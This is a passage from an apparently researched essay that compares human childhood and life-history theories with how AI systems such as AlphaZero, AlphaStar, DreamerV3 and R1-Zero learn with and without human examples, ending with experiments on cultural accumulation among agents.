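Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*, trace the long human childhood to a change in diet. Our ancestors came to specialise in game, roots and other foods that are rich in energy but hard to get. Getting them takes strength, coordination, knowledge and people to cooperate with. Kaplan and colleagues call these embodied capital, extending the economists' idea of human capital. A child who is still growing and learning gives up food production now to produce more later, as a student gives up wages to earn more later.

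In three foraging societies, the Ache of Paraguay, the Hiwi of Venezuela and the Hadza of Tanzania, children did not produce as much food as they ate until their mid to late teens. By 15 they had eaten more than a quarter of the food they could expect to eat in a lifetime, but had acquired less than 5 per cent of what they would ever acquire. Adults supplied the rest, whereas young chimpanzees get nearly all their food for themselves once weaned, at about five.

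Adults have to live long enough to repay this investment. A forager who reaches 15 can expect another 39 years of life, compared with 15 for a chimpanzee. Kaplan and colleagues built a model in which natural selection sets the length of the juvenile period, *t*, to maximise the energy available for reproduction. Leaving out what an animal spends on staying alive, it comes to

*W* = e^(−μ*t*) × *P*(*t*) / (μ − *g*)

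Here μ is the yearly death rate, *P*(*t*) is the food an individual produces each year on becoming an adult, and *g* is the rate at which production keeps growing through learning on the job. Developing for longer raises *P* but also the risk of dying before adulthood. The best time to stop developing is when another year would raise *P* by a proportion equal to the death rate. If 2 per cent die each year, development should continue until another year would add only 2 per cent to adult production.

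Foods that take longer to master therefore favour a longer childhood, and so does a safer life. Learning in adulthood also makes survival more valuable. Cutting the death rate from 3 to 2.5 per cent raises expected adult production by a fifth if *g* is zero, and by a third if *g* is 1 per cent. This is why Kaplan and colleagues think long childhoods, long lives and large brains evolved together.

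But *P* can rise because a child gets bigger as well as because it learns. The model would favour a long childhood even if only strength took time to acquire.

### How long foragers take to learn

Later studies found that children become capable sooner than the original data suggested. In *The life history of human foraging*, Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020) analysed about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites. The average hunter's skill peaks at 33, but he already has 89 per cent of his peak skill at 18 and doesn't fall below that level until after 56. The average age of peak skill ranged from 24 at two sites to 45 at another. Hunters thus keep improving for many years after they can feed themselves, but most improve only a little.

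Few of those records came from children, so Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy collected data on 714 children and adolescents in 28 societies for *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (2022). On average, a five-year-old brought in about 20 per cent as much as a 20-year-old, and a ten-year-old about half. Children collected fruit at adult levels by adolescence, but their returns from tubers and game were still rising at 20. This fits the theory's prediction that harder foods take longer to master.

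Children may also be less of a burden than Kaplan and colleagues thought. Researchers who followed Hadza children on foraging trips, instead of weighing only what they brought home, found that the children often gathered more calories in a day than an adult needs. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) describes this work and uses simulations to show that food from older children could help families through a shortage in the parents' middle age.

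It is harder to tell how much of the delay is due to learning. Pretelli and colleagues measured a general "skill" that combines knowledge with size and strength. They also mention an experiment in which Hadza children who had spent time away at boarding school collected food as fast as those who hadn't. *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* reports that islanders who knew more about the local ecology did not get better returns. These results weaken the learning explanation but don't refute it. If everyone on Pemba knows the essentials, comparing one islander with another can't show how badly someone would do without them. Franklin's crew are a better test of that because they had none of the local knowledge.

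Foraging is also very different from building satellites. In a 2009 study of more advanced technology, the economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors in the United States were getting their first patent at older ages, which supports step 3. But he also found that they were becoming more specialised and working more in teams. Ten specialists can each learn a tenth of a subject, so a population's knowledge can grow much faster than the time any one person spends learning. The extra years of study also come mostly in early adulthood, when people no longer need a parent to keep them alive.

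### Helpless infants and clever parents

A rival theory nearly reverses the order of events. Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, propose that human intelligence evolved because babies were so hard to keep alive. Their model works as a loop:

- A larger brain needs a larger head, which makes birth more dangerous. Larger brains therefore favour earlier birth.
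- A baby born earlier is more helpless and has longer to go before it matures, so it has more time in which to die.
- More intelligent parents lose fewer children. Because intelligence tends to go with brain size, this favours still larger brains, which favour still earlier birth.

In Piantadosi and Kidd's model, a baby whose head has a radius of *h* centimetres has a 1/(1 + e^(*h* − 5.48)) chance of surviving birth. The chance is 50 per cent at 5.48 centimetres, 73 per cent at 4.48 and 27 per cent at 6.48. The chance of then surviving childhood is e^(−γ*M*/*I*), where *M* is the time left until maturity, *I* is the parents' intelligence and γ is how dangerous the world is. If a quarter of children survived childhood, doubling their parents' intelligence would raise the proportion to half.

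Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 for 100 generations. Populations that started with large enough brains and early enough births evolved towards even larger brains and earlier births. Others evolved towards smaller brains and later births. So the loop can't start by itself, and they accept that something else, perhaps a change in the environment, must have brought our ancestors to the point where it could begin.

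The equations don't include tools, food or anything a child might learn. In them, intelligence is only useful for keeping babies alive. The same loop could therefore produce a very intelligent species with a long infancy and no technology. If this loop explains humans, our long childhood and our technology go together because helplessness helped make us intelligent, not because technology takes so long to learn.

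Piantadosi and Kidd tested the idea on 23 groups of closely related primates (genera), leaving out humans and using the age of weaning as a measure of how helpless newborns are. Genera that weaned later tended to be more intelligent, even after allowing for brain size. But late weaning also gives a young animal longer to learn under its mother's protection, so Kaplan's theory could explain the same result. Weaning age is also an odd measure of helplessness, because human foragers wean their children at about two and a half and chimpanzees wean theirs at about five, although human babies are much more helpless.

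In Scientific American's *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?*, the anthropologist Wenda Trevathan argues that the research it covers oversimplifies how parents' intelligence affects infant survival. Researchers also disagree about whether human babies are born early. According to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, they are born about seven months too soon compared with other great apes, judging by the share of adult brain size present at birth. But Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, cite anatomical studies in which newborn human brains are not particularly immature for a mammal. Both could be right, since a brain can be well organised and still have a lot of growing to do.

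Even if the theory is correct, it applies only to animals that give birth to live young. Piantadosi and Kidd point out that in egg-laying animals the skull can form after the egg is laid, so brain size needn't limit how mature the young are when they hatch. A machine's designers don't face that limit either.

### Crows, ravens and octopuses

Primates that learn more from one another tend to have larger brains and longer lives. Sally Street and colleagues (2017) used databases, also described in *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, that cover 184 primate species. They found that more social learning went with longer reproductive years, but not with a longer juvenile period. That fits learning throughout adulthood at least as well as it fits a long childhood.

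The direction of causation is also unclear. *Why big brains?*, a study of primates and carnivores, suggests that slow development helps animals meet the demands of building a large brain. Childhood could then be long mainly because a large brain takes time to grow, and the young happen to spend that time learning. Results in this field also depend heavily on researchers' choice of data and methods, a problem noted in the full title of *Whatever you want*.

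Birds provide a separate test, because their large brains evolved independently. In 2020 Natalie Uomini and colleagues compared corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays, with other perching birds. Corvids had larger brains for their size, took longer to develop and stayed with their parents longer. Uomini and colleagues think the parents feed their young, keep them safe and tolerate being watched. New Caledonian crows, which make tools for extracting insects, depend on their parents for an unusually long time, and during part of it they play with the kinds of objects they will later use.

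High scores on tests of physical and social cognition evidently don't require years of immaturity. Ravens develop much faster than parrots or primates, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Yet at four months old, hand-raised ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most tests in a set adapted from the one Herrmann and colleagues gave to apes and toddlers.

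Octopuses grow up without parents. A female common octopus guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch, and her young feed themselves from the start and live for only a year or two. Yet octopuses can open jars to get at food, and in 2009 Julian Finn and colleagues described veined octopuses that carried coconut shells across the sea floor and later hid inside them. Social life doesn't seem to explain their large brains, and *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reaches that conclusion for octopuses and their relatives.

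So an animal can solve difficult problems without a childhood in which anyone feeds or teaches it. We can't tell whether octopuses lack technology because they have no such childhood, since they also lack long lives, close company and an older generation to learn from, and they can't light a fire underwater. A long-lived, sociable octopus that learned from unrelated adults would be a much better test of step 3, but no such animal is known.

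### Childhood as protected exploration

In Kaplan's theory, children are adults in training. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) thinks children and adults have different roles. Any learner has to choose between exploring to find something better and exploiting what it already knows. Someone who always goes to the same restaurant eats well but never finds out whether the new one is better. In Gopnik's view, childhood evolved as a period when the young can explore because other people bear the consequences of their mistakes, while adults do most of the exploiting.

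She compares this to simulated annealing, a method for searching a large number of possible solutions. The program makes a random change to its current solution and keeps the change if it helps. If the change makes the solution worse, the program keeps it with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where *d* is how much worse the result is and *T* is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls. If *d* is 1, the program accepts the change 61 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2, but less than 1 per cent of the time at 0.2. Accepting worse solutions early on stops the program from settling on the first fairly good one it finds, and as the temperature falls it can refine a better one.

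Children sometimes outperform adults for this reason. In one experiment, adults and preschoolers chose which blocks to put on a machine, knowing that some blocks would earn rewards and others would lose them. The outcome depended on a combination of two features, so a black striped block might lose rewards while black spotted and white striped blocks earned them. After one loss, adults tended to avoid every block that shared a feature with the bad one, such as all the black ones, and never discovered their mistake. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

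Protection seems to encourage this sort of risk-taking. Young rats will approach a signal they have learned to associate with a shock, especially if their mother is nearby, and researchers have found a similar effect in preschool children. But exploration isn't enough to produce technology. Gopnik notes that young children are better than older ones at imagining new uses for a familiar object, but worse than adults at making a useful new tool, which takes planning and self-control.

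Her theory allows for solutions other than childhood. She points out that honeybees divide the work between scouts and foragers, and that one individual can explore at the start of a task and exploit later. Even some of the difference between how children and adults explore might not require a special childhood mind. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* notes that children know less and have more time to use what they discover, which would give any learner a reason to explore early. It adds that the cause of the change in exploration with age is still unclear.

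### What a machine has instead

Cusack and colleagues compare infancy to the pretraining of a foundation model, a large network that is trained before anyone adapts it to particular tasks. They propose that babies spend their helpless months in a similar way, building a general picture of the world that will make later learning easier. This would explain why babies do so little even though their brains are fairly mature. It would also make pretraining the closest thing a language model has to infancy, although a baby learns through its own senses and a language model learns from other people's writing.

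Gopnik's kind of childhood has a closer parallel in reinforcement learning. Developers often have a system try many random actions early in training and fewer as it improves. A program can lose a million games of Go without harm, but mistakes are this safe only in a game or simulation. Sutton wants machines to keep learning in the real world, where exploration can damage equipment or hurt people. Such machines would need limits on what they could try.

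AI training has no equivalent of a parent. A system depends on its developers for power and hardware, but it doesn't have to keep anyone emotionally attached to it to survive. Developers can also save a copy and return to it if later training goes badly, which no parent can do with a child.

An artificial learner might still need a long time to learn, but copying changes Kaplan's calculation. If a system learned for 20 years and its developers then made a thousand copies, that would average about a week of learning per copy.

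Protection matters to any learner that might not survive its own mistakes, but producing many learners can substitute for protecting each one. A common octopus may lay 100,000 eggs or more, and in a stable population only about two survive to breed. Developers can do something similar by training many versions of an AI system and keeping the best.

Teaching is the strongest candidate for a requirement in step 3, because it supplies what trial and error is unlikely to find. But it needn't come from a parent or happen in childhood. A machine can get much of it from written records, as a language model does in pretraining.

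Learning itself does not require affection in any of these theories. Attachment helps explain why adult mammals and birds take on the work of raising young, but investors pay to train AI for other reasons. This is a serious problem for the dependence argument, because affection is the part of childhood that matters most to step 4. Churchland derives a child's morality from attachment, van Schaik and colleagues derive the sense of obligation from parental care, and other researchers trace concern for others to shared child care. A machine could have the time, protection and teaching it needs to master advanced technology without anything that, according to these accounts, gave humans a conscience.

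## What machines have learned with and without human examples

Developers can train two versions of much the same system, one with human examples and one without, an experiment nobody could run on children. They have come close to doing this with Go, StarCraft and Minecraft, and the results help to test Silver and Sutton's claim that experience can take a machine further than imitating people can.

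### Go and the self-play loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds the larger area wins. DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo on 30 million moves by expert players before it began playing against itself, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). Quanta Magazine (2017) describes the training data as 100,000 games by top amateurs. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

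Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games. Its network starts with random weights, so at first it plays random moves. Training then repeats a loop:

1. The network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate, *v*, of who will win.
2. A search program uses these to explore 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
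3. The program plays one of the moves it explored most, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
4. The rules decide the winner. The result, *z*, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the weights to bring *v* closer to *z*, and to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the share of the search that each move received. If the new network wins more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against the old one, it plays the next round.

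The search has to divide its effort between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. At each point it picks the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*T* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, *T* is the total number of tries across all moves, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and *T* is 100. Move A has a *P* of 0.6, 80 tries and an average result of 0.50, so it scores 0.57. Move B has a *P* of 0.1, four tries and an average result of 0.45, so it scores 0.65. The search tries B next, in case the first four tries were misleading.

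The loop works because the search chooses better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to guess immediately the moves that the search took 1,600 tries to find, and the next search starts from those better guesses.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. That score exaggerates the benefit of dropping the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that each of two changes to the network's design added roughly 600 points to the program's Elo rating, a lead that gives a player about a 97 per cent chance of winning a game.

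For a more controlled comparison, they also trained an identical network to predict the moves in human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, was beating it within 24 hours. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero then trained for 40 days, played 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method but had started from human games and relied on some hand-designed features.

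AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then began to choose some previously unknown variations instead. It learned surprisingly late about ladders, chains of captures that can run across the whole board, which human players learn about early.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. Someone who played five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play that many. Human knowledge of Go also came from millions of games, but many people played them over thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero's success therefore doesn't show that a learner could master Go with the experience of one human lifetime.

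Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They called the new program AlphaZero and tested it in matches of 100 games:

| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
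| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. One chip would have needed more than two years. Stockfish judged positions by rules that experts had written and refined over decades, so a program that learned from its own experience beat one that relied on a large body of accumulated human knowledge. Critics thought the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a longer match, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six.

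*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. The learning method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go.

### StarCraft without the replays

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player sees only what is near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

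AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human games, and this alone put it above 84 per cent of players. It then trained for 44 days by reinforcement learning against a league of other agents. Those agents had all started by imitating people too (Google DeepMind, 2019).

To find out how much the human games contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained simplified versions on a single map. They rated each version on an Elo scale where a player that does nothing scores 0:

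- Reinforcement learning with no human data scored 149.
- Imitation with no reinforcement learning scored 936.
- Imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored 1,020.
- Adding a penalty for straying too far from human-like play raised this to 1,400.
- Adding strategies sampled from human games, with a reward for following them, raised it to 1,540.

The game's own "very easy" computer opponent was rated 418, so it should beat the version with no human data about 82 per cent of the time.

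Vinyals and colleagues explain the failure with the example of aircraft. Suppose an agent has learned to fight fairly well with ground troops. To benefit from aircraft, it has to construct the right buildings, produce the aircraft and use them skilfully, which takes thousands of steps, each with about 10²⁶ possible actions. An agent that gets only part of this right will lose more often than before, so training steers it back to ground troops.

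Human games also helped the agent after its initial training. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised the score by only 84 points, but keeping the agent close to human play while it learned added another 380. The human examples kept the agent trying strategies that it would otherwise have abandoned before learning to use them well.

In this test, the method failed without human data, but another method might have succeeded. The simplified versions had limited training, and their designers had built the system around human replays. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, another complicated real-time game, after ten months of self-play without human replays. But its designers had put human knowledge into the program in other ways, by choosing intermediate rewards by hand and scripting some decisions, such as which items to buy.

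### Minecraft and the price of a diamond

Minecraft is closer to the question of technology because its tools build on one another. A player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, she has to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, and smelt the ore to make an iron pickaxe that can mine diamonds.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) used online videos of people playing Minecraft. The videos show the screen but not which keys the players pressed, so the researchers, most of them at OpenAI, paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer the controls from the video. That network added the missing controls to about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned from the result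 to imitate the players.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the agent received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. An agent that started with random weights received almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably. To cut one log, it had to hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. If it had a 50% chance of pressing the button at each step, it would succeed about once in a billion billion attempts.

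The best agent first imitated the videos, then a smaller selection showing the start of the game. After reinforcement learning, it got diamonds in almost 20 per cent of its ten-minute games, compared with 15 per cent for skilled human players given the same task. It made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of games, while the humans did so in 12 per cent. As with AlphaStar, the researchers had to penalise the agent for moving too far from what it had learned by imitation. Without the penalty, it forgot later skills while it was still practising earlier ones.

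Baker and colleagues called such tasks impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning. A year later, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that their algorithm DreamerV3 had collected diamonds without human examples.

DreamerV3 has separate networks for the transition model, value function and policy in Sutton's design. The agent plays the game to collect experience, then practises on imagined sequences up to 16 steps long. Every agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. Each agent trained for nine days on one graphics processor, whereas OpenAI's imitation stage had taken about nine days on 720 of them.

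Hafner and colleagues also ran tests that support Sutton's view that a learner should learn from everything it senses. When they stopped the transition model from learning to reconstruct what the agent saw, performance fell much more than when they stopped it from learning from rewards.

But DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game. Baker's agent used a mouse and keyboard as a person would, dragging items in menus. DreamerV3 had a simpler set of actions, and its designers had changed how blocks break so that it didn't have to hold down a button for so long. This removed the obstacle that had made learning from scratch nearly hopeless for OpenAI. The success rates aren't comparable either, since finding a diamond at some point in training is much easier than finding one in a fifth of all games.

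DreamerV3 also received rewards for a sequence of 12 items leading up to the diamond. The algorithm multiplies the value of a reward by 0.997 for each step of delay, and an experienced player takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to get a diamond. At the start of the game, a reward that far away is worth less than 10⁻³¹ of its full value, so a reward for the diamond alone would have had almost no effect on what the agent did first. The sequence of rewards made wood and stone worth collecting, though it didn't explain how to get each item. People could draw up the sequence because they already knew how to get a diamond.

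The next major version went back to human examples. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field that has since been updated, describes how the agent learned to predict the game from 2,500 hours of people playing. Dreamer 4 then imitated the players and improved by practising inside its own predictions. Human recordings are especially useful when trial and error would be slow or dangerous, as it often is for a robot.

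### What "from scratch" means for reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that had learned to solve difficult mathematics and programming problems without studying worked solutions. Developers usually show a model many good answers before starting reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that stage.

The model writes several answers to each problem, and a simple program rewards the correct ones. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. To score each answer, the training method subtracts the average reward for that problem from the answer's reward, then divides by the spread of the rewards (their standard deviation). Suppose four of 16 answers are correct and each correct answer earns 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so correct answers score about +1.7 and wrong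 ones about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely. If all 16 answers were wrong, they would all score zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

R1-Zero could therefore improve only because pretraining had given it the reasonable first guesses that Patel describes. DeepSeek reported that the model solved about 16 per cent of problems from a difficult American mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and more than 70 per cent afterwards.

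*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) credits R1-Zero's performance to "pure" reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) more accurately attributes it to pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero's reasoning reflects the human text its starting model learned from. It often mixed languages in a single answer, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes to the starting model being trained especially on English and Chinese. DeepSeek then built R1, whose output is easier to read, by adding thousands of training examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style.

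During training, R1-Zero also began to stop and reconsider its earlier steps, often with a word such as "wait". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". But Zichen Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that the base model sometimes did this even before reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened a habit picked up from human writing.

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what it learned from human examples. When Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models solved as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning, and often more. This suggests that the training mainly made models more reliable at solving problems they could already sometimes solve. Researchers at Nvidia later reported that longer training let a model solve some problems that its starting version failed on every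 attempt. The two results are compatible if short training mostly improves reliability and longer training can add new abilities.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system that also learns without problems written by people. A language model invents short programming tasks, and a computer runs the code to check them. For a program that doubles a number and adds three, the model might have to predict that an input of 4 gives 11, find an input that gives 11, or write the program after seeing several inputs and outputs. It earns rewards for solving tasks and for inventing tasks that it can solve only some of the time.

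The "zero" in the title refers only to the examples used in this stage. The algorithm requires a pretrained language model, which has already learned what a program is and much of what people have written about programming.

So "from scratch" can mean two very different things. AlphaZero and DreamerV3 started with random weights and no human examples. R1-Zero and Absolute Zero used no worked solutions in their final stage of training, but they started from models that had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. Of the four, only AlphaZero and DreamerV3 can show what a machine can do without human examples.

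### What people still supplied

Even AlphaZero and DreamerV3 depended on a good deal of human work:

| System | Human examples | World to learn in | What earned a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | None | The exact rules of each game | Winning |
| AlphaStar | Recorded games | StarCraft II | Winning, and following human strategies |
| OpenAI's Minecraft agent | About 70,000 hours of video, plus paid players' recordings | Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard | Each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe |
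| DreamerV3 in Minecraft | None | Minecraft with simpler controls | 12 items ending in a diamond |
| R1-Zero | Pretraining text | Problems with answers that a program could check | Correct answers in the right format |
| Absolute Zero | Pretraining text | A computer that ran its code | Solving tasks and inventing useful ones |

In every case people also chose the task and designed the network and the learning method. These choices can contain a lot of knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's network used a design borrowed from image recognition, which treated the board as a grid. Its training also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value if the board is rotated or reflected, which turned each position into eight. This technique wasn't essential, since AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero without it.

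Silver and colleagues also had to choose a scoring method. The usual rules of Go don't give a clear score if the players stop before settling who controls which area, and programs that play at random often do that. The team instead used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position.

The results are still just as impressive, because none of these inputs showed AlphaZero which moves were good. But they did ensure that it would learn something from playing more games.

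### Where there is no simulator

AlphaZero could look ahead reliably because it had the exact rules, so it could compute exactly what the board would look like after any move. But a simulator of a chemical process that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would get 16 steps in a row right about 85 per cent of the time, and 100 steps only 37 per cent. A learner that searches for the highest score may also settle on a design that scores well only because of a mistake in the simulator.

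A machine can learn to predict its world instead, as DreamerV3 does. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go while searching ahead with a model of the game that it had learned. But it played its training games on a perfect simulator, so it could collect millions of accurate results quickly. If each game had taken a day, as a laboratory test might, AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games of Go would have taken more than 13,000 years to play one after another.

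Science and engineering also have no measure of success as clear as a win at chess. An engineer can measure how much weight a bridge will carry, but a good bridge must also be affordable, last for decades and go where people need it. A scientist may not know in advance which result would count as a discovery. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests. That helps explain why AlphaProof and R1-Zero could learn so much by trial and error. Someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving and whether the tests cover everything the program should do.

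A perfect simulator doesn't guarantee that a learner will meet every important situation, either. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, learned mainly by self-play. From 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained other programs to find its weaknesses, and these eventually won more than 97 per cent of their games against it. One method was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surround the ring, a threat it failed to detect until too late. A strong amateur learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Apparently KataGo had seldom met the situation in training because its opponent was a copy of itself with the same weakness, which players with different experience found quickly.

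### Skill and breadth

DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but Hafner and colleagues trained separate agents for these tasks, so the results don't show that a single general intelligence learned them all without people. An agent that had learned to find diamonds could not use that knowledge to control a robot. Hafner and colleagues left training one model to cover many different worlds to future research.

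None of the systems described here is both broadly capable and free of human examples. R1-Zero covers the widest range of subjects, and it started from human text. AlphaZero shows that a machine can surpass people at a difficult skill without studying them, but this doesn't refute step 1 of the dependence argument, which concerns advanced technology.

DreamerV3's route to a diamond is a little more like technology, since each tool makes the next one possible. A harder test would remove the rewards for the 12 items and give the agent no human examples. If the agent still progressed from wood to an iron pickaxe, it would have discovered for itself which tools were worth making.

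## Whether artificial learners do better by building on one another

In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a simple model in which copying spreads until it brings no average gain, a result that became known as Rogers's paradox. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built on this model to argue that culture doesn't help a population merely because copying takes less effort than learning alone. The model doesn't require the learners to be human, so machines might not gain from a culture of their own either.

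*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) uses a version in which the world changes. Suppose that knowing the right thing to do is worth 1 and that finding it out for oneself subtracts 0.3, so people who do this always gain 0.7. Copying a random member of the previous generation subtracts nothing, but in each generation there is a 5 per cent chance that the right thing to do has changed.

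If half the population finds things out, copiers are right about 90 per cent of the time and gain 0.9, so copying spreads. If only one person in 20 finds things out, most copiers are copying other copiers and are right only 49 per cent of the time, so they gain less than those who find things out. The proportions stop changing when about 12 per cent of people find things out. Copiers are then right 70 per cent of the time, and everyone gains 0.7, the same as if nobody copied.

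Making the model more realistic doesn't necessarily help. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* adds people of different ages and finds the same paradox. A better solution is for copiers to check what they copy, which Magnus Enquist and colleagues called critical social learning. Suppose a copier loses 0.05 by checking an answer and loses the full 0.3 only if the answer is wrong. Le calculates that the average gain then settles at about 0.93. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) extends the model to people who can also learn from an AI system. The paradox remains, but according to Le it disappears if people work things out again after a bad answer.

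### Learning to follow an expert

Machines must be able to learn from one another before they can build on one another's discoveries. At Google DeepMind, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*) trained agents to do this in a simulated three-dimensional world, without any recordings of people. Each agent had to visit several spheres in a hidden order. It gained a point for each correct sphere and lost one for each mistake. With five spheres, an order chosen at random had a one in 12 chance of being right.

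During training, a bot that knew the order was sometimes present and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent earned points only for its own visits, never for matching the bot. In a simple world with four spheres, its behaviour went through four phases:

- It wandered about and scored little.
- It followed the bot.
- It remembered the bot's route and kept going after the bot had left.
- It worked out the order by trial and error, and then completed the route more efficiently than the bot.

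An agent that trained without the bot never reached the last phase. In the five-sphere version, it learned to avoid the spheres altogether because touching them at random usually lost points. Following the bot gave the successful agent enough reward to start learning for itself.

The trained agent could also follow a human player and then repeat the route alone. Every correct route also works in reverse, so the researchers tested whether the agent was copying by having the bot demonstrate one direction or the other. Over 1,000 trials, the agent followed the demonstrated direction on every circuit it completed. But it copied wrong routes just as readily, and kept repeating them after the bot had left. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with bots that were almost always right, and suggest adding unreliable ones.

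The experiment supports Sutton's side of his dispute with Patel about imitation. The agents had no built-in ability to imitate and learned it through reinforcement learning, much as Heyes thinks babies learn it through ordinary association. But the designers had to give the agents a memory and train them to predict the bot's position, which made them pay attention to it. The human test involved only one person, a member of the research team. The agents also learned from programmed experts rather than from one another.

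### Generations of agents

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) had agents learn from earlier agents. Each new generation could watch the best performer of the previous one, but less with each attempt at a task. If an agent had five attempts, its predecessor was visible all the time on the first, then 75, 50 and 25 per cent of the time, and not at all on the last. The agent received no reward for imitation, so it could copy its predecessor to any extent.

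The experiments used three tasks:

- In Memory Sequence, the agent had to predict a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for each mistake.
- In Goal Sequence, it moved around a grid of 49 squares and had to find the right order in which to visit three kinds of goal. It could see only the nine squares in front of it.
- In a version of the travelling salesperson problem, it had to visit every city by a short route without knowing where all the cities were.

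Cook and colleagues studied two kinds of accumulation. In the first, called in-context, the network's weights stay fixed and only its memory of the current task changes. Agents first practised on many other examples of the task alongside an expert that could see the answer but made some mistakes. The researchers then removed the expert, set a new problem and let each generation learn from the last. In the second, called in-weights, a generation lasts a whole training run. Each agent starts with random weights and trains in a world where it can see its predecessor. The researchers compare the first kind to passing on knowledge and the second to passing on skills.

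The researchers counted accumulation as successful if a chain of generations beat a single agent that had learned for as long as the whole chain combined. On Memory Sequence and Goal Sequence, the chains won with both in-context and in-weights accumulation. For in-weights learning on Memory Sequence, one handover was enough to beat an agent that had trained five times as long as one generation. The in-context result for the travelling salesperson problem is weaker. Routes got shorter over the generations, and the chain beat an agent with one generation's experience, but the agent meant for the longer comparison failed to learn the task.

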